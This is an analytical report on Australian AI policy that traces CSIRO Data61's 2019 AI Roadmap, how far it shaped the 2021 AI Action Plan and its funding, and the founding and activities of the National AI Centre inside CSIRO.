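# CSIRO's 2019 AI Roadmap, Australia's 2021 AI Action Plan and the National AI Centre

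## What was the 2019 roadmap, and what did it recommend?

The federal government commissioned Australia's artificial intelligence roadmap in 2018 and released it in November 2019. Researchers at Data61, the data and digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, led the writing. The roadmap, *Artificial Intelligence* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019), argued that Australia was likely to gain by concentrating on a few fields of AI application where it already had strengths, had problems of its own to solve and could sell the results abroad. In June 2021 the government released an AI Action Plan that funded a National AI Centre inside Data61, so the roadmap is the obvious place to look for the origins of both.

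The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) does research for industry and government across many sciences. It expected to have about 5,200 staff in 2018-19, according to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018). Data61's fields include AI, robotics, cybersecurity and data analytics (CSIRO, 2019). The federal department responsible for industry and science (the industry department, for short) makes policy and runs grant programs. It also passes on CSIRO's money, because Parliament appropriates those funds to the department first. The department has changed its name several times and has been the Department of Industry, Science and Resources since 2022.

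### The 2018 Budget commission

The roadmap began as a small item in the May 2018 Budget, which gave $29.9 million over four years to AI and machine learning. The government promised a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national ethics framework to "help identify opportunities in AI and machine learning for Australia" (Budget papers, quoted in Computerworld 2018).

Very little of the $29.9 million was for writing documents. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science put its share at about $26.1 million, and $25.0 million of the measure was for the Cooperative Research Centres Program, which brings businesses and researchers together on joint projects. The education department received about $1.5 million, based on the yearly figures in ICT Career's *Budget brings STEM boost*. That left about $2.3 million for CSIRO, more than half of it in the first year. Data61 was to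 lead both the roadmap and the ethics framework, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Good outcomes for science in Budget 2018* (2018).

The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2018) sets out $0.1 million for Standards Australia, the country's peak non-government standards body, to produce the standards roadmap. Data61's ethics paper came out first, for public consultation in April 2019. The standards roadmap came last, and Standards Australia's *AI* (2020), dated 31 March 2020, describes its launch.

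### Authors and reviewers

The roadmap has twelve authors. Six worked at Data61, including the corresponding author, Stefan Hajkowicz, a senior principal scientist in strategic foresight. Five came from AlphaBeta Advisors, an economics consultancy, and one came from the Office of the Queensland Chief Entrepreneur, part of the Queensland Government.

One of the AlphaBeta names in the citation is "Charlton A", almost certainly Andrew Charlton, who founded the firm in 2015. CSIRO's *Australia's $315bn opportunity* (2018) quotes him as an AlphaBeta director at the launch of an earlier report for Data61. He entered Parliament for Labor in 2022. On 13 May 2025 he became Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About Assistant Minister Charlton*, and he still held the post in November 2026. A Coalition government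 commissioned the roadmap, so his later office is not evidence of why it chose AlphaBeta.

Hundreds of people attended the team's workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. A steering committee oversaw the work, but the acknowledgements do not name its members. Eight people reviewed drafts, though outside review was limited. Five of the reviewers held posts at Data61 (one jointly with the University of New South Wales), two were roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology, and one came from the Australian Council of Learned Academies. The government was the client, and its staff also commented in detail on drafts. CSIRO describes the report as the joint work of Data61 and the industry department.

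### From slow growth to three strategies

Hajkowicz and colleagues began with an economic case for AI, which they defined as a collection of related technologies that solve problems and perform tasks without explicit human guidance. They classed it with electricity as a general purpose technology, one that almost every industry can use. Australian productivity growth over the previous ten years had run at roughly half its 30-year average, and GDP growth had fallen from 5.6% a year in the 1960s to 2.6% in the 2010s. They thought AI could raise growth again.

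The roadmap's headline figure of $315 billion for the Australian economy by 2028 covers all digital technologies, so it is hard to tell how much AI alone might add. The figure comes from a 2018 report by AlphaBeta and Data61, the two organisations that supplied eleven of the roadmap's twelve authors.

Fourteen advanced economies had announced $86 billion of AI programs within a few years, most of it public money. Hajkowicz and colleagues considered Australia's own research good but scattered, and their executive summary calls the country's capabilities "deep, but distributed". They counted 285 applications of AI around the country, with 152 in companies, 93 in governments and 40 in research organisations. Of the 72 AI start-ups they surveyed, 84% reported developing or adapting novel algorithms rather than only using ready-made tools. The roadmap's three strategies are different ways of dealing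 with how scattered these capabilities were.

Technological specialisation means choosing a small number of fields and directing resources at them. This strategy has the most evidence behind it. A study of European Union countries from 1969 to 1998 and another of 20 OECD countries from 1975 to 1990 both linked specialisation in technology to faster growth. But both periods ended long before the current wave of AI, and the studies measured how specialised an economy was, not whether a government had chosen its fields. The roadmap partly conceded the second point. Its examples were Pittsburgh, which by its account moved from making steel to selling expertise in it under a government strategy, and Cambridge, where a technology industry grew up around a university with hardly any central control. It also warned that a country might pick the wrong field.

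Mission-directed research starts instead from a national problem with a measurable goal. The roadmap's example was a British mission to use AI against chronic disease by 2030. The UK government estimated that AI and other innovations could bring 50,000 more early cancer diagnoses and 20,000 fewer deaths within five years of diagnosis. Hajkowicz and colleagues suggested that Australia might also want a bold target for early cancer diagnosis, but did not propose a number. They added that missions could complement the specialisations.

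The last strategy, business and knowledge ecosystems, is the most relevant to what the government did later. An ecosystem here means the network of companies, research bodies, agencies and people with something to contribute. The strategy is to map that network and help ideas and resources move through it. Australian capability was already spread across many institutions and places, so the roadmap suggested that this approach could be effective. It said that ecosystems "avoid or reduce the need to create new centralised institutes".

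The support for this advice is fairly weak. The roadmap relies on a 1993 *Harvard Business Review* article about Apple, the later growth of the big technology companies, and a reorganisation that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had announced less than six months before the roadmap came out. Still, the advice is clear enough, and it leans against the idea of a National AI Centre.

### Three tests and three specialisations

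The roadmap uses "AI specialisation" for a field of application in which Australia should concentrate its effort. A field qualified if Australia had existing strengths in it, had a large problem of its own to solve there, and could export the solution. Three fields qualified, and the table gives some of the evidence that Hajkowicz and colleagues offered for each.

| Specialisation | Existing strength | Problem at home | Export potential |
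|---|---|---|---|
| Health, ageing and disability | The bionic eye, a retinal implant; Saluda Medical's nerve-stimulation technology for chronic pain | Health spending of $181 billion in 2016–17; median wait for residential aged care up from 84 days in 2016 to 121 in 2018 | A global market of $140–190 billion in precision healthcare by 2028 |
| Cities, towns and infrastructure | A Sydney traffic-signal system at work in 27 countries; Cohda Wireless, a supplier to over 60% of trials of connected vehicles | 1,137 road deaths in 2018; congestion costs of $16.5 billion in 2015 | A global market of $20–30 billion in data-driven urban management by 2028 |
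| Natural resources and environment | AgBot II, a weeding robot; driverless trucks in the Pilbara mines; CSIRO's automation of underground coal mining | A farm workforce down by 23,000 in a decade; gold ore at about a tenth of its grade in the late 1800s | World food production that may need to rise by 35% between 2015 and 2030 |

The tests were less selective than they seem. The team published no scores and no list of fields that failed, and the three chosen fields are very broad. Together they cover hospitals, aged care, roads, electricity, construction, cybersecurity, farming, mining and conservation. Riley reported in *AI roadmap points to co-creation* that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, said the idea was to put more effort into "fewer, bigger things".

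The tests also look at least partly like a justification for fields that CSIRO and Data61 already favoured. AlphaBeta and Data61 had named eight promising areas for digital innovation in 2018, and five of them (precision healthcare, digital agriculture, data-driven urban management, cyber-physical security, and smart exploration and production) fall inside the roadmap's three fields. In November 2018 CSIRO had announced its own $19 million AI research program, with targets that included food, health, resources and the environment, as CSIRO (2019) noted when it publicised the roadmap. This doesn't make the specialisations a bad choice, since an organisation that asks where the country is strong will naturally look at where it has been working.

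Hajkowicz and colleagues called the result "an early and emerging analysis" and expected later work to refine it. They also said that the specialisations should not limit core AI research in other areas, since many benefits would arise by chance.

### Seven foundations

The team thought Australia would need to act in seven areas, whichever fields it chose. The first is a specialist workforce. From more than four million job advertisements and other data, the team estimated that there were 6,600 AI specialists, up from 650 in 2014, and that industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030. Many other workers would have to change jobs or learn new skills, and the second area is helping them do so early.

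Data governance and access come third, because machine learning systems need data to train on. The roadmap's example is Google DeepMind's work on acute kidney injury with the Royal Free Hospital in London, where designing the algorithms was less of a challenge than handling 1.6 million patient records with enough privacy. Trust is fourth, because users give up some control to a machine and often cannot see how it works, so developers have to earn their confidence. Next is research and development, on which Australia spent 1.9% of GDP, compared with an OECD average of 2.4%.

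The sixth foundation is digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. Farm robots are of limited use without an adequate connection, which much of remote Australia lacks. The seventh is standards, interoperability and ethics, which the roadmap covers in a single paragraph and largely leaves to the ethics paper.

### What is missing

The roadmap presents its foundations as things that government, industry and the community "should consider". None comes with a new program that has a price, a deadline and someone to run it. The roadmap contains no costed programs, requests no Budget money and proposes no national centre. Its diagram of the path to 2030 has four stages, from experimentation to new industries, but no intermediate dates. The conclusion is one paragraph about machines that learn and makes no recommendations. Perhaps the closest the roadmap comes to assigning the federal government a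 task is a remark that the government "could consider leading the coordination" of a specialisation strategy.

This is partly because the roadmap was commissioned to identify opportunities, not to set out a spending plan. Hajkowicz and colleagues similarly said they aimed to help guide future investment, start a national dialogue and inform the government's thinking about possible directions.

### Release and reception

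Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, released the roadmap on 15 November 2019 at Techtonic, a national AI summit at Old Parliament House in Canberra with more than 100 participants from research and industry. In *Opening keynote at Techtonic*, Andrews called it "the Government's AI Roadmap", a firmer status than the roadmap itself had claimed, but then said only that it "informs the Government's approach". She had launched eight ethics principles the week before. In the afternoon, participants discussed the roadmap and joined policy sessions on AI adoption, development, skills and applications. Andrews said the results of these sessions would help shape the government's further work.

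Her summary of the specialisations differed from the roadmap in one respect, the omission of mining, which is one of the industries where the roadmap's evidence of Australian strength is best. Under natural resources, both the speech and that day's media release, the Australian Government's *AI the next frontier to solving national challenges*, list agriculture, fisheries, forestry and environmental management.

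*Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*, an article in the trade publication iTnews, had a sceptical headline but was mostly a straight summary of the 68-page roadmap. Its one dry aside was that the vision "handily" rested on examples that were already on the market or close to it. That is a fair description of the roadmap's method, since the first test rewards existing strengths, but it is also a reason to doubt how much industry could learn from the document.

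The Committee for Melbourne's *A Federal Government Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was warmer, welcoming "helpful initial guidance". The committee was not a neutral judge, because its AI taskforce had Data61 on the steering committee.

The sharpest criticism was about funding. Clare O'Neil, Labor's innovation spokeswoman, told Riley that the government's policy discussion had come late and without resources. She compared the $29.9 million in the 2018 Budget with more than $30 billion that China was seeking to invest, $2.7 billion from South Korea and $2.4 billion over five years from France. The comparison is rough because it mixes plans with commitments and omits existing Australian funding, such as the $243 million that the Australian Research Council had awarded since 2010 for pure research in AI and image processing. Even so, France's average annual commitment was more than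 60 times Australia's average annual new funding.

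## How much of the roadmap went into the 2021 Action Plan and its funding?

The Action Plan of June 2021 cites the roadmap four times, but the roadmap had little visible effect on how the government divided the plan's $124.1 million. Only one of the four new funding items had a rule tying it to the roadmap's specialisations. That $33.7 million program had not launched by October 2022.

### The 2020 discussion paper

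Work on the plan became public in October 2020, when the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources released a discussion paper, *An AI Action Plan for all Australians*, and invited submissions until November. The paper drew on the roadmap more openly than the final plan would. It adapted Data61's definition of AI, repeated the roadmap's total for AI programs abroad, and reprinted all three of the roadmap's specialisations as areas where Australia might have an advantage. The department added natural disasters, cyber security and space as further opportunities, although the roadmap had already included cyber security under cities and infrastructure.

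The department grouped its possible actions into four streams: business, research, people and society. It traced these streams to opportunities and challenges that emerged from Techtonic and from public consultation on the roadmap and the ethics framework. The streams therefore came at least partly from what people told the government, which may differ from what Hajkowicz and colleagues concluded. The discussion paper does not include the roadmap's structure of three strategies and seven foundations, though several of the foundations, such as workforce and trust, fit easily within the streams.

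The roadmap was mostly about where Australia should concentrate its effort, while much of the business stream was about getting ordinary companies to use AI at all. The department listed low awareness, limited capability, poor access to data and a lack of relatable case studies as common barriers. It also presented AI as part of the recovery from COVID-19 and as a help to the Modern Manufacturing Strategy, a $1.5 billion program from the 2020–21 Budget, both of which came after the roadmap.

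### Four focus areas and four citations

Christian Porter, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, launched the plan at a second Techtonic summit in June 2021. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia’s AI Action Plan* (2021) turned each stream into a focus area:

| Discussion paper, 2020 | Action Plan, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Business | Developing and adopting AI to transform Australian businesses |
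| People | Creating an environment to grow and attract the world's best AI talent |
| Research | Using cutting edge AI technologies to solve Australia's national challenges |
| Society | Making Australia a global leader in responsible and inclusive AI |

Each focus area has three tiers: direct AI measures, programs for technology and digital skills in general, and broad policy settings. Some items in the lower tiers, such as a wage subsidy for apprentices, have little to do with AI. Porter wrote in his foreword that the government had directly invested almost half a billion dollars in AI since 2018. The new money was only about a quarter of that, and the plan's list of direct measures also includes more than $200 million in Australian Research Council grants.

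The plan cites the roadmap four times, first for a definition of AI that the department had changed. The discussion paper and the plan say AI works without explicit human guidance only "in some cases", so their definition covers much more software than the roadmap's. The department also took a workforce forecast from the roadmap, and credited Data61 with showing how AI could lower energy costs, improve health and protect the environment. These examples of national challenges loosely match the three specialisations, which the plan never lists.

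The remaining citation matters most, because it is part of a program's design. AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia was to give grants to businesses that piloted AI on problems of national significance. The government would choose the problems, focusing on "areas of AI specialisation identified in the Artificial Intelligence Roadmap". The plan names three other sources in the same sentence: the National Science and Research Priorities, CSIRO's missions and areas that support the Modern Manufacturing Strategy. The roadmap's fields were also broad enough to cover almost any national problem.

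The roadmap is not on the plan's own list of sources, which consists of nearly 90 submissions on the discussion paper, various workshops and consultations, and insights from the first Techtonic. This omission may not mean much, since participants at Techtonic had discussed the roadmap. But the plan names the Modern Manufacturing Strategy eight times, twice as often as it cites the roadmap. When it singles out industries, it usually draws on that strategy's six National Manufacturing Priorities, which include medical products, space, and resources and critical minerals.

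### The forecast of 161,000 workers

The Action Plan changed the meaning of the workforce forecast. Hajkowicz and colleagues had based the forecast on more than four million job advertisements, of which they classified 5,200, about one in 770, as closely related to AI. Their estimate for the total AI workforce in 2030 was 32,000 to 161,000, and they attributed the wide range to uncertainty about scientific advances and how far industry would adopt AI.

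The roadmap's summary page gave industry's need as "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers", which omitted the low end of the range and presented a total as an increase. The discussion paper returned to the full range, but the Action Plan cites the summary page and refers to "up to 161,000 additional" workers.

Confusing the total with the increase makes fairly little difference, because subtracting the existing 6,600 specialists still leaves an increase of about 154,000 at the top of the range. Leaving out the low end is more serious, because reaching a workforce of 32,000 would take only about 25,000 more people, roughly a sixth as many.

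The department used the roadmap's forecast of demand for AI specialists in its chapter on talent, where the main new AI measure was a program of at least 234 scholarships. Those scholarships would meet less than 1% of the need, even at the low end of the forecast range. The forecast supports the general view that Australia was short of specialists, but it doesn't help much in judging whether 234 was a sensible number. The roadmap also counted about 500,000 information and communications technology workers with the right foundations to specialise in AI, a figure the plan leaves out. This suggests that retraining could have mattered at least as much as new graduates.

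### The $124.1 million

The government set the funding before it published the plan. Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced the package on 6 May 2021, five days before the Budget. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources (2021) gave the total as $124.1 million in its Budget statements and called the Action Plan "forthcoming". The plan's citations of the roadmap are therefore weak evidence that the roadmap influenced the funding amounts, although officials may well have worked on the plan and the Budget together.

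| Program | New funding | What it was for | Documented link to the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and four Capability Centres | $53.8 million over four years | Coordinating AI expertise; helping small and medium businesses adopt AI | None |
| AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia | $33.7 million over four years | Business pilots of AI on national challenges | Direct: the specialisations were one of four sources of challenges |
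| Next Generation AI Graduates | $24.7 million over six years | At least 234 scholarships, from honours to doctoral level | Indirect: the workforce forecast appears in the same chapter |
| Catalysing the AI Opportunity in our Regions | $12.0 million | Up to 36 grants of $250,000 to $1 million for regional projects | None |

The rounded amounts add up to $124.2 million. AI Solutions makes up 27% of the total. Adding the graduates program, which has a weaker link to the roadmap, brings the share to 47%.

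The largest item, $53.8 million, covered both the Centre and the Capability Centres. Because the government announced them together, it was easy to credit the Centre with the full amount, as CSIRO's *2021-22 Federal Budget Statement* (2021) did. The technology news site InnovationAus reported that a "$50 million" centre was on its way.

The Centre's share was almost certainly much smaller. In *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*, Melissa Price, the Minister for Science and Technology, offered up to $11 million to each of the four Capability Centres. Electronics Online reported the offer on 1 April 2022 in *$44m for AI and digital capability centres, AI Assurance Framework mandated*. If the $44 million came out of the original $53.8 million, the Centre was left with $9.8 million over four years, or about $2.5 million a year. This is an inference from two announcements almost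 a year apart, and it is probably an upper limit, because four grants of $11 million would use the whole $44 million and leave nothing for running the grants program.

### Who proposed a national centre?

It is hard to say where the idea for the Centre came from. The roadmap is an unlikely source because it favoured networks of existing organisations over new central institutes. The discussion paper's list of potential actions did not include a national centre either.

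The idea predated both documents. InnovationAus pointed out that Labor had pledged a similar centre during the 2019 election campaign, and the Victorian government offered $1 million on condition that the centre went to Victoria. By 2020 several states were also supporting hubs, including the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide and the AI Hub in Brisbane. The Coalition may have taken the idea from any of these, or from a submission on its discussion paper.

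In the Parliamentary Library briefing *Budget Review 2021–22 Index*, Tim Brennan treated the roadmap as one of several precursors to the AI measures as a whole. The others were the $29.9 million from the 2018 Budget, the ethics framework, a report on AI by the Australian Council of Learned Academies, and *Australia 2030*, a strategy in which the advisory body Innovation and Science Australia recommended prioritising AI development.

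The plan gave the Centre the task of coordinating Australian expertise and working "across the entire AI ecosystem", which fits the roadmap's finding that capability was scattered. A small coordinating body inside Data61 is also much closer to the roadmap's ecosystem strategy than a large new research institute would have been. But the plan cites nothing from the roadmap in support of the Centre, so these similarities don't show that the roadmap influenced its creation.

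### Complaints about the size of the package

Industry groups mostly welcomed the money but wanted more. In April 2021 the Australian Information Industry Association, the peak body for technology companies, had called for $250 million to fund a national AI strategy, about twice what the government provided. On Budget night AIIA (2021) called the Budget a good start towards a leading digital economy, but wanted more for AI and health technology. Its chief executive, Ron Gauci, told InnovationAus that Australia would keep falling behind without significant investment in commercialising AI.

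Brennan reported similar reactions from IT Professionals Australia, which thought the commitments fell short of what Australia needed to lead in AI, and from Simon Lucey of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, who wanted more investment in research to match most other advanced economies. Critics compared the package with France's €1.5 billion and Germany's €3 billion. All these groups stood to gain from a larger package, but France and Germany had committed more even relative to the size of their economies.

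Brennan also cited Tony Boyd of the *Australian Financial Review*, who wrote that many AI scientists had left the country after CSIRO absorbed the research centre National ICT Australia in 2015, and that their departure made it harder to train new specialists. If so, scholarships alone would not have fixed the problem, because students also need supervisors.

### What happened to the programs

The more immediate problem was slow spending. The plan scheduled the Centre, all four Capability Centres, and the first rounds of regional and AI Solutions grants to begin in 2021–22. By the time Labor won the election in May 2022, only the Centre and the graduates program had started. In October 2022, InnovationAus reported that the government had spent only a third of the $22 million set aside for the first year. Applications for the Capability Centres and the regional grants had opened, but no minister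 had announced any recipients. AI Solutions had not opened.

In the plan, the department promised to measure progress and report on it each year "where possible". It is unclear whether any of these reports appeared.

Labor's spending audit, published with the October 2022 Budget, did not cut the AI programs. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Budget Measures* (2022) lists $506.4 million of savings in the industry and science portfolio, all from three items: $303.7 million from manufacturing programs, $197.7 million from the Entrepreneurs' Programme and $5.0 million from a trial facility for thermochemical technology. The Action Plan had counted the Modern Manufacturing Strategy and the Entrepreneurs' Programme as general support for AI, so the audit did cut some of that support. The same Budget also reversed a tax change for software and other intangible assets that the plan had included among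 its policy settings.

The government ended the Capability Centres program in the May 2023 Budget. According to the official grants page, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*, it decided to repurpose funding from "various technology-focused programs" and would award no more Capability Centres grants. The decision may also have covered AI Solutions and the regional grants, but the notice is only about the Capability Centres.

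The May 2023 Budget also provided $17 million for a smaller program, AI Adopt, with up to five centres to help small and medium businesses use AI safely. It opened for applications that December. In 2024 Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, named four centres that would share $16.3 million. Brandon How, in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*, gives the amounts:

- Digital Transformation Australia, with the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Hub, received the maximum of $5 million to work with manufacturers.
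- Redgrid received $4.2 million, mainly for regional businesses in farming, forestry, fisheries and renewable energy.
- A centre led by Boab AI, which the Victorian government had helped to establish, received just under $4 million.
- elevenM, a privacy and cybersecurity consultancy, received $3.1 million and planned to develop a software tool for AI assurance.

The Coalition's $44 million program never produced a centre. How says it "never opened", which is slightly unfair because Price had invited applications in 2022. Jones, in *Husic’s $17 million AI déjà vu*, called AI Adopt a similar program with a third of the budget, though the share was closer to two fifths. The maximum grant fell from $11 million to $5 million.

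Both governments asked their centres to concentrate on particular fields, as the roadmap had recommended, but neither used the roadmap's list. Price told applicants to choose a field that supported the National Manufacturing Priorities or the Digital Growth Priorities in the government's Digital Economy Strategy. Husic used the priority areas of the National Reconstruction Fund, Labor's new $15 billion investment fund. Those areas overlap heavily with the roadmap's specialisations, since they include medical science, transport, resources and agriculture, but Labor had chosen them for industry policy in general.

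## How was the National AI Centre founded, and what did it do inside CSIRO?

The National AI Centre opened in December 2021 as a coordinating team inside Data61. By June 2024 it had set up a network for responsible AI, a directory of AI suppliers, and a program of reports and events. There is very little evidence on whether more businesses used AI because of the centre. Most of its work promoted AI in general, and it rarely focused on the roadmap's three specialisations.

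### From Budget item to launch

The May 2021 Budget gave CSIRO the job of managing the Centre. CSIRO said at the time that its appropriation funding would not change, so the Centre was an extra task with separate funding.

Melissa Price launched the Centre on 14 December 2021. In her media release, *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), she described it mainly as a way to help businesses. She said it would connect small and medium enterprises with talent, knowledge and tools, and attract investment and specialists to Australia.

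On the same day, CSIRO named Stela Solar as the centre's first director. She was Microsoft's global director of AI solution sales and strategy and would start in Sydney in late January 2022, according to CSIRO (2021). Cheryl George, who had led engagement for CSIRO's missions, became executive manager.

Solar had worked for Microsoft for three years in Sydney and then seven in Seattle (Sadler, *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*). Her degrees are in commerce and in interaction design and electronic arts (CSIRO's *Ms Stela Solar*). Her experience was in selling technology and working with business partners, not in research, which suited a centre whose main job was to get companies to use AI.

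### The mandate

In the Action Plan, the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources asked the Centre to coordinate expertise and help small and medium businesses. It also asked the Centre to support projects that improved business capability, bring industry and researchers together, attract investment, and keep the work of the four Capability Centres aligned.

The four Capability Centres never opened, so the National AI Centre had none to align. This also made its work with small businesses harder. The plan had made the Capability Centres the "front door" where a small business could find tools, advice and training. Sadler reported that at the launch, the government was already using that phrase for the National AI Centre. The Centre's audience was the whole country, but it had to work without the Capability Centres that were meant to do much of the hands-on work.

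The plan's "signs of success" for the Centre are vague. Australia would have "the foundations for a strong and connected Australian AI and digital ecosystem", and this would speed up the development and adoption of AI. The department set no number, baseline or date, and almost any activity could count as laying foundations.

### What it meant to sit inside Data61

CSIRO gave two main reasons for hosting the Centre. It was the national science agency, with some of the country's leading AI researchers, and it considered itself uniquely placed to represent the Australian AI sector abroad. The first reason is weakened by the fact that the Centre did no research of its own. Solar (2024), in *Doing AI well*, told the Royal Society of New South Wales that the Centre had no researchers and worked with commercial organisations every day. But it could easily draw on CSIRO's researchers, and it commissioned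 them to write its largest report.

According to CSIRO's *Participant information statement*, the Centre's staff were CSIRO employees, and CSIRO, the industry department and Google jointly funded it. The Centre also supplied internal reports to the department. It was therefore not directly under the minister, but it was not independent of government either, and one of its funders, Google, sells AI.

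Brookes reported in *National AI Centre unveils plan to double skills, business adoption* that CSIRO received $44.79 million in federal funding over four years for the Centre and the graduate programs together. Most of this was probably for scholarships, since CSIRO was delivering $47.3 million worth of them over six years. That total is consistent with the Centre receiving at most about $2.5 million a year.

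Google became the first foundation partner in 2022, and the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a think tank with business members, joined later. Brookes puts the foundation partner fee at $250,000 a year. If Google paid the standard fee, it was contributing at least a tenth as much as the federal government did under the original funding.

In return, foundation partners helped create frameworks, demonstration projects, AI tools and guidance for executives. Google could therefore help shape the advice its potential customers received. There is no sign that it slanted any guide, but the arrangement was a conflict of interest for a public body that told businesses which AI practices to trust.

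### Three targets for 2024

The Centre held its first public event in 2022. Solar and Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, set out three targets that were much easier to test than anything in the Action Plan:

- Raise Australia's general level of AI skills from below the global average to above it by 2024.
- Double the adoption of AI by Australian businesses by 2024.
- Move Australia from 11th to eighth on Stanford University's AI vibrancy index, which compares countries' overall AI environments.

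Solar called the third a "bold ambition", though the other two were at least as bold for an organisation of this size. Brookes reports no starting figure for business adoption, which would be needed to check whether it had doubled. A country's rank also depends on what other countries do.

Whittle said the Centre aimed to avoid fragmentation. It would build a network of experts and would not develop or commercialise AI itself. It chose three themes: responsible AI, diversity and inclusion, and AI at scale. The Design Institute of Australia's *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note* explains that AI at scale meant helping businesses move from pilot projects to full production. None of the three themes is a field of application like those in the roadmap.

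### The Responsible AI Network

The Centre's best-known program was the Responsible AI Network, which Ed Husic and the Centre launched on 16 March 2023. It offered businesses guidance, tools, learning modules and a community of practice. CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023) lists its subjects as law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology, and the Centre later added design.

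Nine organisations joined at the start as "knowledge partners". The Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association, the Tech Council of Australia and CEDA represented business or had business members. Data61, the Gradient Institute, The Ethics Centre and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney brought research and ethics expertise, and the ninth partner was Standards Australia. The Governance Institute became the tenth, advising on corporate risk and accountability. CSIRO describes what each partner was to provide, but does not say how many businesses joined or used the guidance.

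Solar argued for the Network on the grounds that businesses were unprepared. In *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, she predicted that a wave of international standards would catch companies by surprise.

The Network's first major publication was a guide to putting the government's eight AI ethics principles into practice, written by the Gradient Institute, which CSIRO had helped to found in 2018. The guide recommends impact assessments, careful selection of data, measures of fairness, pilot studies and staff training. Some of the advice is simple, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. What counts as fair depends on the case, so the company responsible for a system should consult the people the system affects.

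CSIRO's release for the guide, *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), cites a survey in which 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure this. The survey is good evidence that businesses needed the guide, but it can't show whether the guide worked because it was done before the guide was released.

### Responsible AI as a route to adoption

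Solar thought businesses could use AI responsibly without being held back. When she was appointed, she told Trend (2021) that countries with guidelines and a coordinated vision for using AI benefit most from it. In her Royal Society talk, she said that the public debate had become polarised and that people sometimes treated basic uses of machine learning as high-risk. She pointed out that some of Sydney's transport systems had relied on such methods for 40 years.

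Solar's first advice to companies was to adopt a policy on generative AI. By her figures, 30 to 40% of employees were using it at work, and 68% were not telling anyone. A manager who doesn't know about this use cannot control what information staff share or with which services. Solar argued that companies were better off knowing about a use that didn't fit their strategy than having staff hide it.

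This is sensible advice, and companies could follow it without buying anything. But good guidance will sometimes lead a company to drop or delay a system, which would count as a failure against a target of doubling adoption.

The Albanese government made responsible AI a larger part of the Centre's job in the May 2023 Budget, two months after the Network began. The Budget extended the Centre and its role in developing governance and industry capabilities, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Budget May 2023-24* (2023). This was part of a package of $101.2 million over five years, but the law firm doesn't give the Centre's share. The package also funded a grants program that would begin with quantum computing, a centre for the quantum industry, and support for small businesses through what became AI Adopt.

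### The directory

The Centre also built a public directory of Australian AI suppliers, called the Australian AI Ecosystem Discoverability Platform. Companies nominated themselves for free on a form that took less than 15 minutes, and the Centre could reject their nominations. Users could filter the results by industry, business area, type of AI technology and type of help offered (CSIRO's *AI capabilities directory*).

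A survey for the Centre suggests why a directory might help. In CSIRO's *Australia's AI ecosystem momentum* (2023), 30% of AI service providers said they could not find suitable partners in Australia to meet specific client needs. Companies that bought AI used an average of four providers per project, and just 17% had worked with one.

The directory was fairly small, though. It listed 126 companies when Hajkowicz, Bratanova and colleagues used it as one of their sources for *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2023). They identified 544 companies headquartered in Australia whose main business was making and selling AI, so the directory covered at most 23% of them. Some interviewees still could not find local suppliers and turned to foreign ones. The researchers suggested expanding the directory and making more people aware of it.

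### Reports and events

*Australia's AI ecosystem momentum* was the Centre's report on how businesses were using AI. Forrester Consulting surveyed 200 business decision-makers and AI providers in late 2022 and interviewed four more. Companies that had adopted AI reported average time savings of 30% and average extra revenue of $361,315 per AI project. The main worries were security, privacy and poor data, which a shortage of skills made worse.

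The revenue figure deserves some caution because it relies on managers' own estimates and excludes project costs, and a few large companies could have raised the average. Forrester also defined AI broadly enough to include a good deal of ordinary business automation.

The December 2023 report by Hajkowicz and his colleagues covers the supply side in much more detail. They began with 1,606 possible AI companies and kept 544 after checking, of which 204 had opened in the previous five years. More than half were in eight clusters across Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Adelaide and Perth. Australia produced 1.6% of the world's AI research but only about 0.2% of AI patent applications, counted by where the inventor lived. In CSIRO's *Livestock medtech and horticulture key AI opportunities for Australia report finds* (2023), Solar used this gap to argue for turning more research into products.

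The Centre released that report during its first AI Month, which ran from 15 November to 15 December 2023 (CSIRO, *Australia's first ever AI Month launches*, 2023). The program had more than 50 events around the country, according to Information Age's *CSIRO kicks off inaugural AI Month*.

### Did more businesses adopt AI?

Ten partners, 126 listed companies and 50 events are counts of activity. To show that the Centre increased adoption, CSIRO would have needed at least a baseline, a later measurement and a way to separate the Centre's effect from other causes. The Forrester survey could have served as a rough baseline. But the report by Hajkowicz and his colleagues, published only weeks before the year in which adoption was supposed to have doubled, left adoption and its effects on productivity to possible future editions.

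Even a clear rise would be hard to credit to the Centre. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many employees then started using generative AI without encouragement from any national program. Solar's figures on hidden use suggest that much of this growth happened without their employers' knowledge or the Centre's help.

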